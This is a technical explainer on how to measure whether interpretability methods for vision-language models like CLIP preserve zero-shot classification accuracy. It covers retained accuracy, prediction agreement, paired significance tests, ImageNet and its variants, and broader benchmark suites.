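# Testing whether interpretability methods preserve the zero-shot accuracy of vision-language models

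## How zero-shot classification works and how its preservation is measured

A contrastive vision-language model is a neural network trained to place matching images and texts close together in a shared vector space. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and a later one is Google's SigLIP. Such a model can sort images into categories that a user names in plain words, without learning from labelled examples of those categories. This is called zero-shot classification.

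The vectors used in zero-shot classification are lists of several hundred numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Interpretability researchers have therefore built methods that re-express the vectors in readable terms, such as a weighted list of words, or that switch off parts of the network whose role they have identified. Either change can damage the model. Researchers can measure the damage by running the original and altered models on the same classification test, though the result depends a good deal on which test they choose and which figure they report.

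### From an image to a class name

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder that turns an image into a vector, called its embedding, and another that turns text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training increased the cosine similarity between every image and its own text and decreased the similarity between the image and all the other texts. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their magnitudes. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

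Classification reuses this matching skill. The user lists the candidate classes, puts each name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and passes the sentences through the text encoder. The prediction is the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. With *v* for the image embedding and *t<sub>k</sub>* for the text embedding of class *k*:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\|v\|\,\|t_k\|}$$

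CLIP also multiplies the similarities by a learned constant and converts them into probabilities, but neither step changes their order, so neither affects accuracy. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) describes the procedure as retrieving the class text nearest to the image. Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" for datasets on which CLIP was not trained, although its 400 million training images from the web surely include many examples of common classes such as cats.

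Suppose each embedding has three numbers, though CLIP's have 512 or more, and the image embedding is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). All vectors in this example have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity. If the text embedding for the first class is (0.6, 0.8, 0), its similarity to the image is 2/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.93.

| Text | Text embedding | Similarity to the original image embedding | Similarity to a reconstructed embedding, (0.80, 0.36, 0.48) |
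|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a tabby cat." | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | **0.93** | 0.77 |
| "A photo of a red fox." | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.73 | **0.93** |
| "A photo of a beagle." | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The classifier predicts "tabby cat" from the original embedding. In the last column, an interpretability method has replaced the image embedding with an approximation. The two vectors are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, but the prediction changes to "red fox". A small reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the classifier still works, and checking this requires running the classification.

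### Which methods accuracy can test

An accuracy test is informative about only some interpretability methods for CLIP, depending on what they do to the model.

Some methods replace the image embedding with a reconstructed embedding, a vector rebuilt from a description in readable terms, and use it to classify the image. The readable terms often come from a concept vocabulary, a list of words or phrases that the text encoder turns into vectors *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The method then looks for weights such that *w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + … is close to the image embedding, preferably with most of the weights at or near zero so that a person can read the rest. SpLiCE, introduced by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings*, works this way. According to Peirone, Pistilli and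 colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, a vocabulary can come from human annotators, a language model, or frequent terms in image captions. Vocabulary sizes vary widely: Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, started from lists that GPT-3 generated from class names, with 370 concepts for a dataset of bird species and 4,751 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Their method, EZPC, projects both the image and the class texts onto the concepts and compares them there, so it replaces the embeddings on both sides of the formula.

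A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without a word list. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal activations from a few active features out of many, and it finds the features itself. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, write the reconstruction of an activation *x* as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b$$

where *n<sub>j</sub>* is the direction that belongs to feature *j*, *f<sub>j</sub>(x)* is the strength of that feature on this input, and *b* is a constant vector. Their SAEs expand 768 numbers into 49,152 features. Somebody must then work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. With a concept vocabulary the names are there from the start, but a sum of text embeddings may be a poor match for an image embedding, since CLIP places images and texts in rather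 different regions of the shared space. In both cases the test is the same: put the rebuilt vector where the original was, let the rest of the model run, and count the correct predictions. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that swapping in SAE reconstructions at CLIP's last layer usually lowers zero-shot accuracy.

Other methods remove or edit an internal part of the model and leave the rest unchanged. Joseph and colleagues, for example, switched off SAE features that respond to blond hair while CLIP sorted celebrity portraits by gender. Such an edit is meant to change the predictions that relied on hair colour, so perfect agreement with the original predictions would mean it had no effect. The relevant measures are overall accuracy, which should hold steady or rise, and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup of images where the model does worst.

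Heatmap methods colour the regions of an image that contributed most to a prediction. They don't change the model's answers, so "retained accuracy" is 100% for good and random heatmaps alike and can't be used to test these methods. Sammani and Deligiannis also point out that on photographs of different dog breeds, a heatmap may cover the whole dog without showing whether the snout or the ears decided the prediction. To score their heatmaps, Ozdemir and colleagues, who also classify through concepts, compared them with outlines of the birds in the images and counted how often the most strongly activated patch fell on the bird. This test measures position and doesn't show whether classification accuracy is preserved.

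Replacement is also arguably a harder test of an explanation than deletion. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar (2025) argues that checking whether concepts represent a model's computation requires a surrogate, a procedure that computes the output from the concepts. Kumar also argues that tests that delete a concept and measure the drop in score don't measure faithfulness properly. A method that classifies from reconstructed embeddings provides such a surrogate, and accuracy is one way to evaluate it.

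### Retained accuracy and the level of chance

Retained accuracy is the interpretable version's accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy on the same test. If CLIP classifies 60% of the images correctly and the interpretable version 48%, retained accuracy is 80%.

This ratio is too kind on tests with few classes. Suppose that accuracy on a two-class test falls from 90% to 70%. The ratio is 78%, which sounds tolerable, but a coin would score 50%. The original stood 40 points above guessing and the altered model stands 20 points above it, so half of the ability has gone. The chance-corrected form makes this visible:

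$$\frac{A_{\text{new}} - \text{chance}}{A_{\text{old}} - \text{chance}} = \frac{70 - 50}{90 - 50} = 50\%$$

With a hundred classes of equal size, chance accuracy is 1% and the correction makes little difference. The same drop gives 77.5% with the correction and 77.8% with the plain ratio. When one class is much larger than the others, always predicting that class is more accurate than random guessing, so the accuracy of that strategy is a fairer baseline than chance.

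The corrected figure is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the original model is barely better than chance. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at several specialised tasks, including counting objects and detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. If the original scores 54% on a two-class test and the interpretable version scores 52%, the formula gives 50%, but if the interpretable version scores 53%, it gives 75%. On such a dataset, it is more honest to report the two accuracies without the ratio.

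Work on SAEs uses a measure of the same form, with loss in place of accuracy. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs in language models, defines "loss recovered" as (*H*\* − *H*<sub>0</sub>)/(*H*<sub>orig</sub> − *H*<sub>0</sub>), where *H*<sub>orig</sub> is the model's ordinary prediction loss, *H*\* is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and *H*<sub>0</sub> is the loss when the activation is set to zero. The zeroed model replaces chance as the baseline, and it can perform very poorly.

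The results that Joseph and colleagues list for CLIP show why the percentage of loss recovered should be reported with the raw losses. At one setting of the SAE on the network's first layer, the reconstruction raised the loss from 3.412 to 3.501, and zeroing the layer raised it to 4.339, so 90.35% of the loss counts as recovered. At the same setting on the second layer, the reconstruction raised the loss from 3.414 to 4.521, an increase about twelve times as large. But zeroing that layer raised the loss to 16.305, so the score was 91.42%, slightly better than for the first layer.

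### Prediction agreement

Two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Prediction agreement, which several papers call faithfulness, is the share of images for which the interpretable version and the original predict the same class, whether or not it is correct.

Two classifiers can disagree on many images even when retained accuracy is 100%. For example, two classifiers that are each right on 70 of 100 images agree on all 100 if they give the same wrong answers on the same 30. If they fail on the same 30 but choose different wrong classes for each image, they agree on 70. If they fail on separate images, exactly one of them is right on each of those 60, so they agree only on the other 40. In general, two classifiers with accuracies *a* and *b* can agree on at most 1 − |*a* − *b*| of the images, and when *a* + *b* exceeds 1 they must agree on at least *a* + *b* − 1.

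Real results lie between these limits. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, Ozdemir and colleagues fitted EZPC with 80 of the classes and held out the other 20. Accuracy fell from 37.0% with CLIP to 36.5% with EZPC on the first group, and from 45.4% to 44.9% on the held-out classes, a retained accuracy of about 99% in both. Yet the two models chose the same class on only 80.26% of the images. Accuracy barely changes when EZPC gains about as many correct answers as it loses. It also stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another, which probably accounts for part of the disagreement here, since CLIP was wrong on more than half of these images.

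People who compress language models ran into the same problem earlier. Like interpretability researchers, they replace a model with an altered version and want to claim that nothing has changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, "flips", and found many of them even when the accuracies were nearly equal. In one example from *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a compressed copy scored 49.8% and the original 49.6%, but 15.8% of the copy's answers differed from those of a much less compressed copy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed model with its baseline. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right.

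Whether retained accuracy or agreement matters more depends on the use. Retained accuracy is enough for someone who wants a readable classifier to work with. Someone who wants to know why CLIP labeled a particular photograph "fox" needs a version that gives the same label, even when the animal is a cat, so agreement is the better guide. But agreement compares only the top class and ignores changes in the rest of the ranking. Ozdemir and colleagues therefore also report rank correlations over the classes, and Kumar argues for measures that include every output class.

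### Comparing two models on the same images

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for language models, which apply unchanged to images. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent images, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. At 60% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.49 points and the interval is about ±1 point. Small tests are much less precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model at 50% accuracy on 164 questions. Worst-group accuracy is often measured on a few hundred images, so it can be similarly imprecise.

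When two models face the same images, treating their scores as two separate samples throws information away. Some images are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out once one compares them image by image. Suppose that the original gets 6,000 of 10,000 images right and the interpretable version 5,900:

| | Interpretable version right | Interpretable version wrong |
|---|---|---|
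| **Original right** | 5,500 | 500 |
| **Original wrong** | 400 | 3,600 |

Treating the scores as independent gives the 1-point difference a standard error of 0.69 points and a confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.4, which includes zero. The paired calculation uses the difference on each image, which is zero for the 9,100 images where both models are right or both are wrong. This reduces the standard error to 0.30 points and narrows the interval to between 0.4 and 1.6, so the loss is statistically significant. McNemar's test gives the same result using only the 900 images where only one model is right. If neither model were better, these would split about 450 to 450 with a standard deviation of 15, and the actual split of 500 to 400 is more than three standard deviations from that.

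Failing to find a difference isn't enough to show that a method preserves accuracy, because a small enough test will never detect one. Singh recommends choosing a margin in advance and then testing whether the true difference lies within it. The number of images required grows with the share on which exactly one model is right, and with the inverse square of the margin. If that share is 9%, as in the example above, and the two models are truly equally accurate, Singh's formula gives about 1,400 images for a margin of 2 points and about 22,000 for a margin of half a point.

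None of these error bars includes the random variation from fitting the method. When Ozdemir and colleagues reduced EZPC to 250 randomly chosen concepts and trained it with three random seeds, accuracy on held-out classes varied by about one point between runs.

### What has to stay the same

Comparing a model with its interpretable version measures the accuracy lost to interpretability only if everything else is the same in both runs, including the prompts. Radford and colleagues found that on ImageNet, the template "A photo of a {label}." adds 1.3 points of accuracy over the bare class name, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates adds another 3.5. Testing the interpretable version with 80 templates and the original with bare class names would therefore give the interpretable version an advantage of almost 5 points, enough to hide a moderate loss.

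Class names matter for a similar reason. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a dog, though the text encoder may encode it as an athlete. Some datasets, including the flower collection Flowers102, seem to have been released with numbered classes and no names, so different teams may test with different lists of names. The set of candidate classes must also stay fixed. In Ozdemir and colleagues' experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, unmodified CLIP reached 85.5% accuracy on images from the 20 held-out classes when only those 20 were candidates, and 70.7% when all 100 were.

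The accuracy lost with a given method also varies with the model weights, including across the different sizes of CLIP. Ozdemir and colleagues summarise accuracy on those hundred classes as the harmonic mean of the figures for fitted and held-out classes. EZPC lowered this mean by 1.1 points with CLIP's smallest ResNet as the image encoder, and by 0.2 points with a large SigLIP model.

Published figures for different methods are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same paper. Peirone and colleagues, who used a small vision transformer from the CLIP family, found that SpLiCE scored 42.91% on ImageNet against 61.92% for the original model, a retained accuracy of 69%. Ozdemir and colleagues, who used the ResNet and the harmonic mean, report 30.0% against 53.0% for SpLiCE, a retained accuracy of 57%, so dividing by the original's score did not remove the difference between the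 two set-ups. Comparisons within a paper are safer because researchers normally run every method on the same weights and images, but they also need checking. For example, Peirone and colleagues took the concept vocabulary for their own method from ImageNet captions, but took the one for SpLiCE from LAION, a large collection of web images with their texts.

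## ImageNet and its variants: what they test and what they miss

The usual test for an altered CLIP model is zero-shot classification on ImageNet-1k, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. *CLIP-Map* (2026), for example, still compares methods of compressing CLIP by their ImageNet accuracy. A good result shows that the altered model can name common objects and animals in ordinary photographs, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can classify textures, tissue slides or satellite images of fields.

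### What ImageNet-1k contains

The full ImageNet collection held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The thousand-class version comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions, which is largely how it became the standard benchmark. The organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that they gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to confirm that each photograph showed the right thing. Since 2012 the thousand-class version has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images.

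According to *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), 398 of the classes are animals: 269 wild, 127 domestic breeds and two extinct. Dogs account for 120 classes, because the organisers replaced 90 older classes with dog breeds in 2012 to make the task more fine-grained. Most of the other classes are manufactured objects. The photographs tend to show their subject large and close, filling 35.8% of the picture on average, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier competition dataset.

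ImageNet's labels are less reliable than they first seemed. Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors in 1,500 test images. Luccioni and Rolnick later had ecologists examine all 13,450 validation images of wild animals, and the ecologists judged 12% of the labels wrong, or about 1,600 images, which is 3% of the whole validation set. An interpretable version of CLIP can be marked wrong on these images for naming the right species. The original model is scored against the same labels, so the errors probably distort each model's accuracy more than the difference between the two, but a loss of half a percentage point on ImageNet still deserves some caution.

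ImageNet still has advantages for measuring lost accuracy. With 50,000 images, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 60% is about ±0.4 points. Chance accuracy is 0.1%, so retained accuracy needs no correction for guessing. CLIP's accuracy is also high enough (76.2% for the best of the original models) for a drop to be measurable.

### Five variants

Several groups have built new test sets around ImageNet's classes to find out whether good classifiers stay good when the pictures change.

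| Dataset | Images | Classes | What is new in the images | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Fresh photographs, collected in the original way | Same |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a standard classifier got wrong | Subset |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions | Subset |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches | Same |
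| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313 | Household objects at random angles and in random places | 113 shared, 200 new |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest change. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using Flickr photographs from a similar period and workers from the same marketplace. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. The relation between the two scores was close to a straight line:

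$$\text{accuracy on V2} = 1.11 \times \text{accuracy on ImageNet} - 20.2$$

Recht and colleagues attribute the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 to harder images, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. If the drop came from overfitting, after years of tuning models on the same validation images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. For an interpretability method, ImageNet-V2 tests whether someone tuned the method's settings too closely to the original validation set, but it adds no new subject matter.

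In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A from unedited photographs that a classifier misclassifies. They downloaded images for 200 classes and deleted every one that a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, got right. They then kept at most 15 examples of each kind of misclassification and chose the final images by hand. For dragonflies, these three steps cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, then 1,452, then 80. A different network, DenseNet-121, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, though ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% on normal photographs of these classes. They put human accuracy at about 90%. Because a ResNet-50 did the filtering, ImageNet-A measures difficulty for networks of that kind, and CLIP scores much higher on it.

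ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the picture. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021), so a painting of a strawberry is unlike anything in the original set. ImageNet-R's 30,000 renditions came mainly from Flickr searches using words such as "cartoon" and "embroidery" (*The Many Faces of Robustness*, 2020). ImageNet-Sketch's 50,000 sketches came from image searches limited to black and white (*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, 2019). Some classes had fewer than 50 usable sketches, so flipped and rotated copies filled the gaps. Because these copies are not independent images, the usual error bars for ImageNet-Sketch are a little too narrow.

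ObjectNet is the only one of the five with many labels that ImageNet lacks. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomised the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet. They can only be scored on the 113 classes the two datasets share, which hold 18,574 of the images according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). A zero-shot model can take all 313 class names as candidates, so a paper should report which set of names it used. The licence forbids using the images to adjust any model, so no interpretability method should have been fitted on them.

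Scores on the variants are easy to misread because the candidate classes differ. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) lists 88.9% for a large CLIP model on ImageNet-R, 77.1% on ImageNet-A and 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP is unlikely to recognize tattoos and origami more easily than photographs. Both variants have only 200 classes, and their creators avoided pairs as close as the Norwich terrier and the Norfolk terrier. The fair comparison for ImageNet-R is therefore with ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

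### What the shared labels leave untested

Four of the five variants contain no class from outside ImageNet's thousand, and the zero-shot formula shows why that limits them. Suppose the original embedding *v* leads to class *a*, and the reconstructed embedding is *v* − *e*, where *e* is the reconstruction error. The prediction stays the same if, for every other class *b*,

$$e \cdot (t_a - t_b) < v \cdot (t_a - t_b)$$

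The error can lower accuracy only along the directions *t<sub>a</sub>* − *t<sub>b</sub>* that separate one class name from another. A sketch or an odd camera angle changes *v* and *e*, but the class names are still ImageNet's, so the directions are too. A method could preserve the directions that separate a teapot from a beagle but lose those that separate forest from pasture in a satellite photograph, and testing on the four variants would not reliably reveal the loss.

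ImageNet leaves many directions untested. It has a few scene classes, such as "valley", but the organisers removed others, including "New Zealand beach", when they began asking competitors to draw boxes around objects. A single class covers all traffic and street signs. Textures, land use seen from above, microscope slides and printed words are largely absent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that earlier researchers used collections of textures and scenes as examples of images outside ImageNet's distribution.

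Even for animals, which ImageNet covers in most detail, a good score may not carry over to other kinds of images. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 vision transformers on nine ecology tasks with images from drones, camera traps, microscopes and museum specimens. ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation in their scores and misranked 30% of the models that scored above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens trained a small classifier on top of each model, so the scores are not zero-shot, but they do show that Flickr photographs of animals are a poor substitute for camera-trap images.

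### Methods fitted on the test's own classes

Interpretability methods are often built from ImageNet data too. For example, Ozdemir and colleagues and Peirone and colleagues drew their concept vocabularies from its class names and captions. These words are likely to cover what distinguishes ImageNet classes but may omit what matters for others. Evaluating such a method on ImageNet therefore tests it on the classes where it is most likely to do well.

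The same overlap occurs in work that switches off parts of the network. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes a method for suppressing attention heads, the units through which a transformer combines information from different parts of an image. The method selected heads using 500 image-text pairs from ImageNet's training set, with text in the style of the zero-shot prompts, and raised accuracy on the validation set by 1 to 1.5 points. The validation test used new images but the same classes and prompt style, so accuracy could still have fallen on aircraft or satellite images.

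CLIP's developers at OpenAI trained a linear classifier for ImageNet's classes on CLIP's image embeddings. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and also improved on ImageNet-V2. But it fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. These four variants, whose images differ more from ImageNet's, can therefore reveal that a change suits ImageNet in particular, while ImageNet-V2 is too similar to do so.

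### Earlier tests on practical datasets

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took 19 networks, from AlexNet (2012) to much newer designs, with ImageNet accuracies of 57% to 83%. They retrained each one on six datasets collected for practical purposes, tuning the training carefully each time. The table gives their results for networks above 70% on ImageNet. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, so a slope of 0.1 means that ten more points on ImageNet went with one more point on the task.

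| Dataset | Task | Correlation with ImageNet | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | 15 kinds of animal | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| APTOS 2019 | Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | 28 protein labels in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Melanoma or not | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | Four leaf diseases or a healthy leaf | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | Ten kinds of land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

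Models with higher ImageNet accuracy did clearly better only on the camera-trap and protein images. The protein result surprised Fang and colleagues because microscope slides look nothing like ImageNet images, whereas leaf photographs, which do resemble them, showed almost no gain.

A flat line can also mean that a task is already solved. EuroSAT nearly is, since every network above 60% on ImageNet exceeded 98.5% on it after retraining. The eye-disease task still has room for improvement, because extra training data, larger images and more varied image distortions raised the same networks' scores by at least 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

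Earlier work had found a strong correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on twelve other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all twelve, like ImageNet, consist of images from the web. They also repeated the earlier CIFAR-10 test with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation, so the procedure does not explain why their results on practical datasets differed. For four of the six practical datasets, a network's average score on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet score did.

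These results are mainly of historical interest here, because the networks are old and learned each task from labelled examples. But they suggest that accuracy on images from the web, where CLIP's training data also came from, may be a poor guide to accuracy on images from clinics, satellites and camera traps.

### Household objects around the world

Richards and colleagues tested 98 models, including several CLIP models, on two sets of household-object photographs, using ImageNet's class names. DollarStreet has 38,000 photographs from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six world regions. For each test set, they fitted a line relating the models' scores to their ImageNet accuracy. Each additional point on ImageNet was associated with an average of 1.44 more points across ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but only 0.53 more on DollarStreet. They summarise the gap as 2.5-fold,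 while the DollarStreet figures alone give 2.7. The older models scored very low on drawings, which left more room for improvement and probably accounts for some of the gap.

ImageNet accuracy nonetheless explained 93% of the variation between models on DollarStreet, compared with about 75% on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. It was therefore a good guide to how the models ranked on DollarStreet, but it greatly overstated how much they had improved there. Estimating that improvement requires the slope of the fit as well as the correlation.

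Averages also hid regional gaps. On DollarStreet, accuracy was highest for European homes and lowest for African ones. The gap averaged 14.5 points in the ResNet family and was 17.0 points in the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. The DollarStreet gap more than tripled from the weakest model tested to the best, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) saw a similar pattern in the CLIP models they trained for *DATACOMP*. On DollarStreet, the more accurate models had a larger gap between average accuracy and accuracy for the poorest homes, but there was no such trend on GeoDE.

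If an interpretable version of CLIP loses two points of accuracy overall on a dataset with four regions of equal size, it could have lost two points in every region, or eight points in one and none in the others. Reporting the retained accuracy for each region would distinguish the two cases.

### Does ImageNet accuracy stand in for the average?

Gadre and colleagues also give the best argument for relying on ImageNet. They trained hundreds of CLIP models on different selections of web data and tested each on DataComp, their suite of 38 tasks. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average over the suite was 0.99. ImageNet is therefore a very good stand-in for the full suite when only one dataset can be used, at least for choosing between training sets.

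However, the models in that calculation vary widely in quality. The smallest training runs produced models with 2% to 5% ImageNet accuracy, and the best run reached 79.2%. Almost any two measures of quality will rise together over such a range. The correlation is only about 0.8 among the eight models that Gadre and colleagues list at the largest scale with ImageNet accuracies between 72% and 79%.

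Two of the eight models rank in opposite orders on ImageNet and on the full suite. Their training data came from the same sources, but one model was trained on some of them six times as often. That model had higher ImageNet accuracy (77.6% against 76.6%) but a lower average over the suite (64.9% against 65.9%). Researchers often argue in interpretability papers about losses of about one percentage point.

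The average also does not represent every task. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on individual datasets varied widely and was sometimes negative. Where it was close to zero, the models were often performing near chance, so some of the weak correlations reflect tasks that none of the models could do.

A more basic difficulty is that all of this concerns differences between models. More data and more computing power improve a CLIP model at nearly everything, so its scores rise together. One can write the accuracy of model *i* on dataset *d* roughly as

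$$A_{i,d} \approx a_d + b_d\, q_i$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the model's general quality, and *a<sub>d</sub>* and *b<sub>d</sub>* are constants for the dataset. If *q* varies a great deal, the scores correlate strongly. An interpretability method need not act through *q* at all. It may remove exactly what one dataset needs and leave the rest alone. Strength in the left arm and the right arm correlates across people too, but a broken left arm doesn't weaken the right.

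Testing this requires scores for the same model before and after a change. Retraining is one such change, though its purpose differs from that of an interpretability method. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives scores for a CLIP model before and after two kinds of retraining on ImageNet, TeCoA and FARE, which are meant to stop tiny malicious changes to an image from altering the prediction. The scores below are for ordinary images, with retained accuracy in brackets.

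| Dataset | Original CLIP | After TeCoA | After FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 67.4% | 52.4% (78%) | 54.9% (81%) |
| Caltech-101, common objects | 84.0% | 82.6% (98%) | 83.4% (99%) |
| Flowers102 | 56.2% | 48.5% (86%) | 57.6% (102%) |
| Stanford Cars | 42.8% | 34.2% (80%) | 47.3% (111%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.8% | 41.3% (66%) | 52.3% (83%) |
| EuroSAT | 41.0% | 20.1% (49%) | 22.0% (54%) |
| Average of 15 datasets without ImageNet | 62.5% | 53.6% (86%) | 58.3% (93%) |

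The damage varies widely between datasets. After TeCoA retraining, the model keeps 98% of its accuracy on Caltech-101 but 49% on EuroSAT, or about 32% after correcting for chance among EuroSAT's ten classes. On ImageNet it keeps 78%, which is far from both figures and also lower than the share it keeps of its average accuracy, even though it was retrained on ImageNet. A test on ImageNet alone can therefore exaggerate the overall damage as well as hide it.

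ImageNet is also a poor guide to how much two methods differ on other datasets. FARE beats TeCoA by 2.5 points on ImageNet, but by 13 on cars and less than 2 on satellite images.

Fine-tuning without any defence against malicious images can also reduce accuracy unevenly across datasets. In *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), fine-tuning a large CLIP model this way on captioned images lowered average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%. The loss was especially clear on fine-grained datasets, and accuracy at identifying aircraft models fell to 25.8%.

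## Broad test suites: VTAB, DataComp, UniBench and MIEB

Damage to an altered CLIP model can vary greatly between datasets, so the model should be tested on many of them. Several groups have assembled test suites, which are fixed collections of datasets with shared code, prompts and scoring rules. But they built these suites to compare different models or training sets, and some conventions that suit that purpose can hide how a change affected a single model.

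### CLIP's own collection and VTAB

Later suites took many of their classification datasets from the 27 that CLIP's developers used, which include ImageNet and datasets of pets, cars, food, satellite images, traffic signs and tissue slides. The developers wanted to compare a model given no labelled examples with one trained on each task. On 16 of the 27 datasets, zero-shot CLIP beat a classifier trained on ResNet-50 features. The developers also wrote prompts for particular kinds of image, such as "a satellite photo of a {label}." The original collection is now difficult to reproduce exactly because some of the datasets have restrictive licences or are no longer available in their original form.

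The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) is older than CLIP. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues designed it to measure how well a pre-trained network adapts to a new task after seeing 1,000 labelled examples (*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, 2019). It has 19 tasks in three groups.

| Group | Tasks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 7 | Ordinary photographs of objects, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and house numbers |
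| Specialised | 4 | Satellite and aerial images, tissue slides, retinal scans |
| Structured | 8 | Counting objects or judging distance, position or angle, mostly in computer-generated scenes |

Zhai and colleagues turned every task into classification so the same code could run on all of them. In the structured group, a class may therefore be a range of distances or one of 18 viewing angles. A network can learn such classes from examples, but a zero-shot model has to match each image to a sentence, and few web captions state the camera angle.

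VTAB's overall score is the mean accuracy over its 19 tasks. Fine-tuning and testing a ResNet-50 takes three hours on one Nvidia P100, an old data-centre GPU, but a zero-shot test skips the fine-tuning.

### ELEVATER and DataComp

*ELEVATER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a public toolkit to replace the private selections of datasets on which different groups were testing CLIP-like models. The toolkit covers 20 classification datasets, all also in CLIP's collection, and 35 datasets for locating objects in images. The classification datasets have 192,677 test images and 1,151 classes in total. A small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) has an average zero-shot score of 56.64 on them.

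ImageNet is not among the 20 datasets, so it does not affect the average. Li and colleagues also encoded the class names with CLIP's text encoder and found that the embeddings were somewhat more spread out than ImageNet's, with a standard deviation of 0.680 against 0.610. More varied names are useful for testing reconstructed embeddings because they cover more of the directions in which a reconstruction error can change a prediction.

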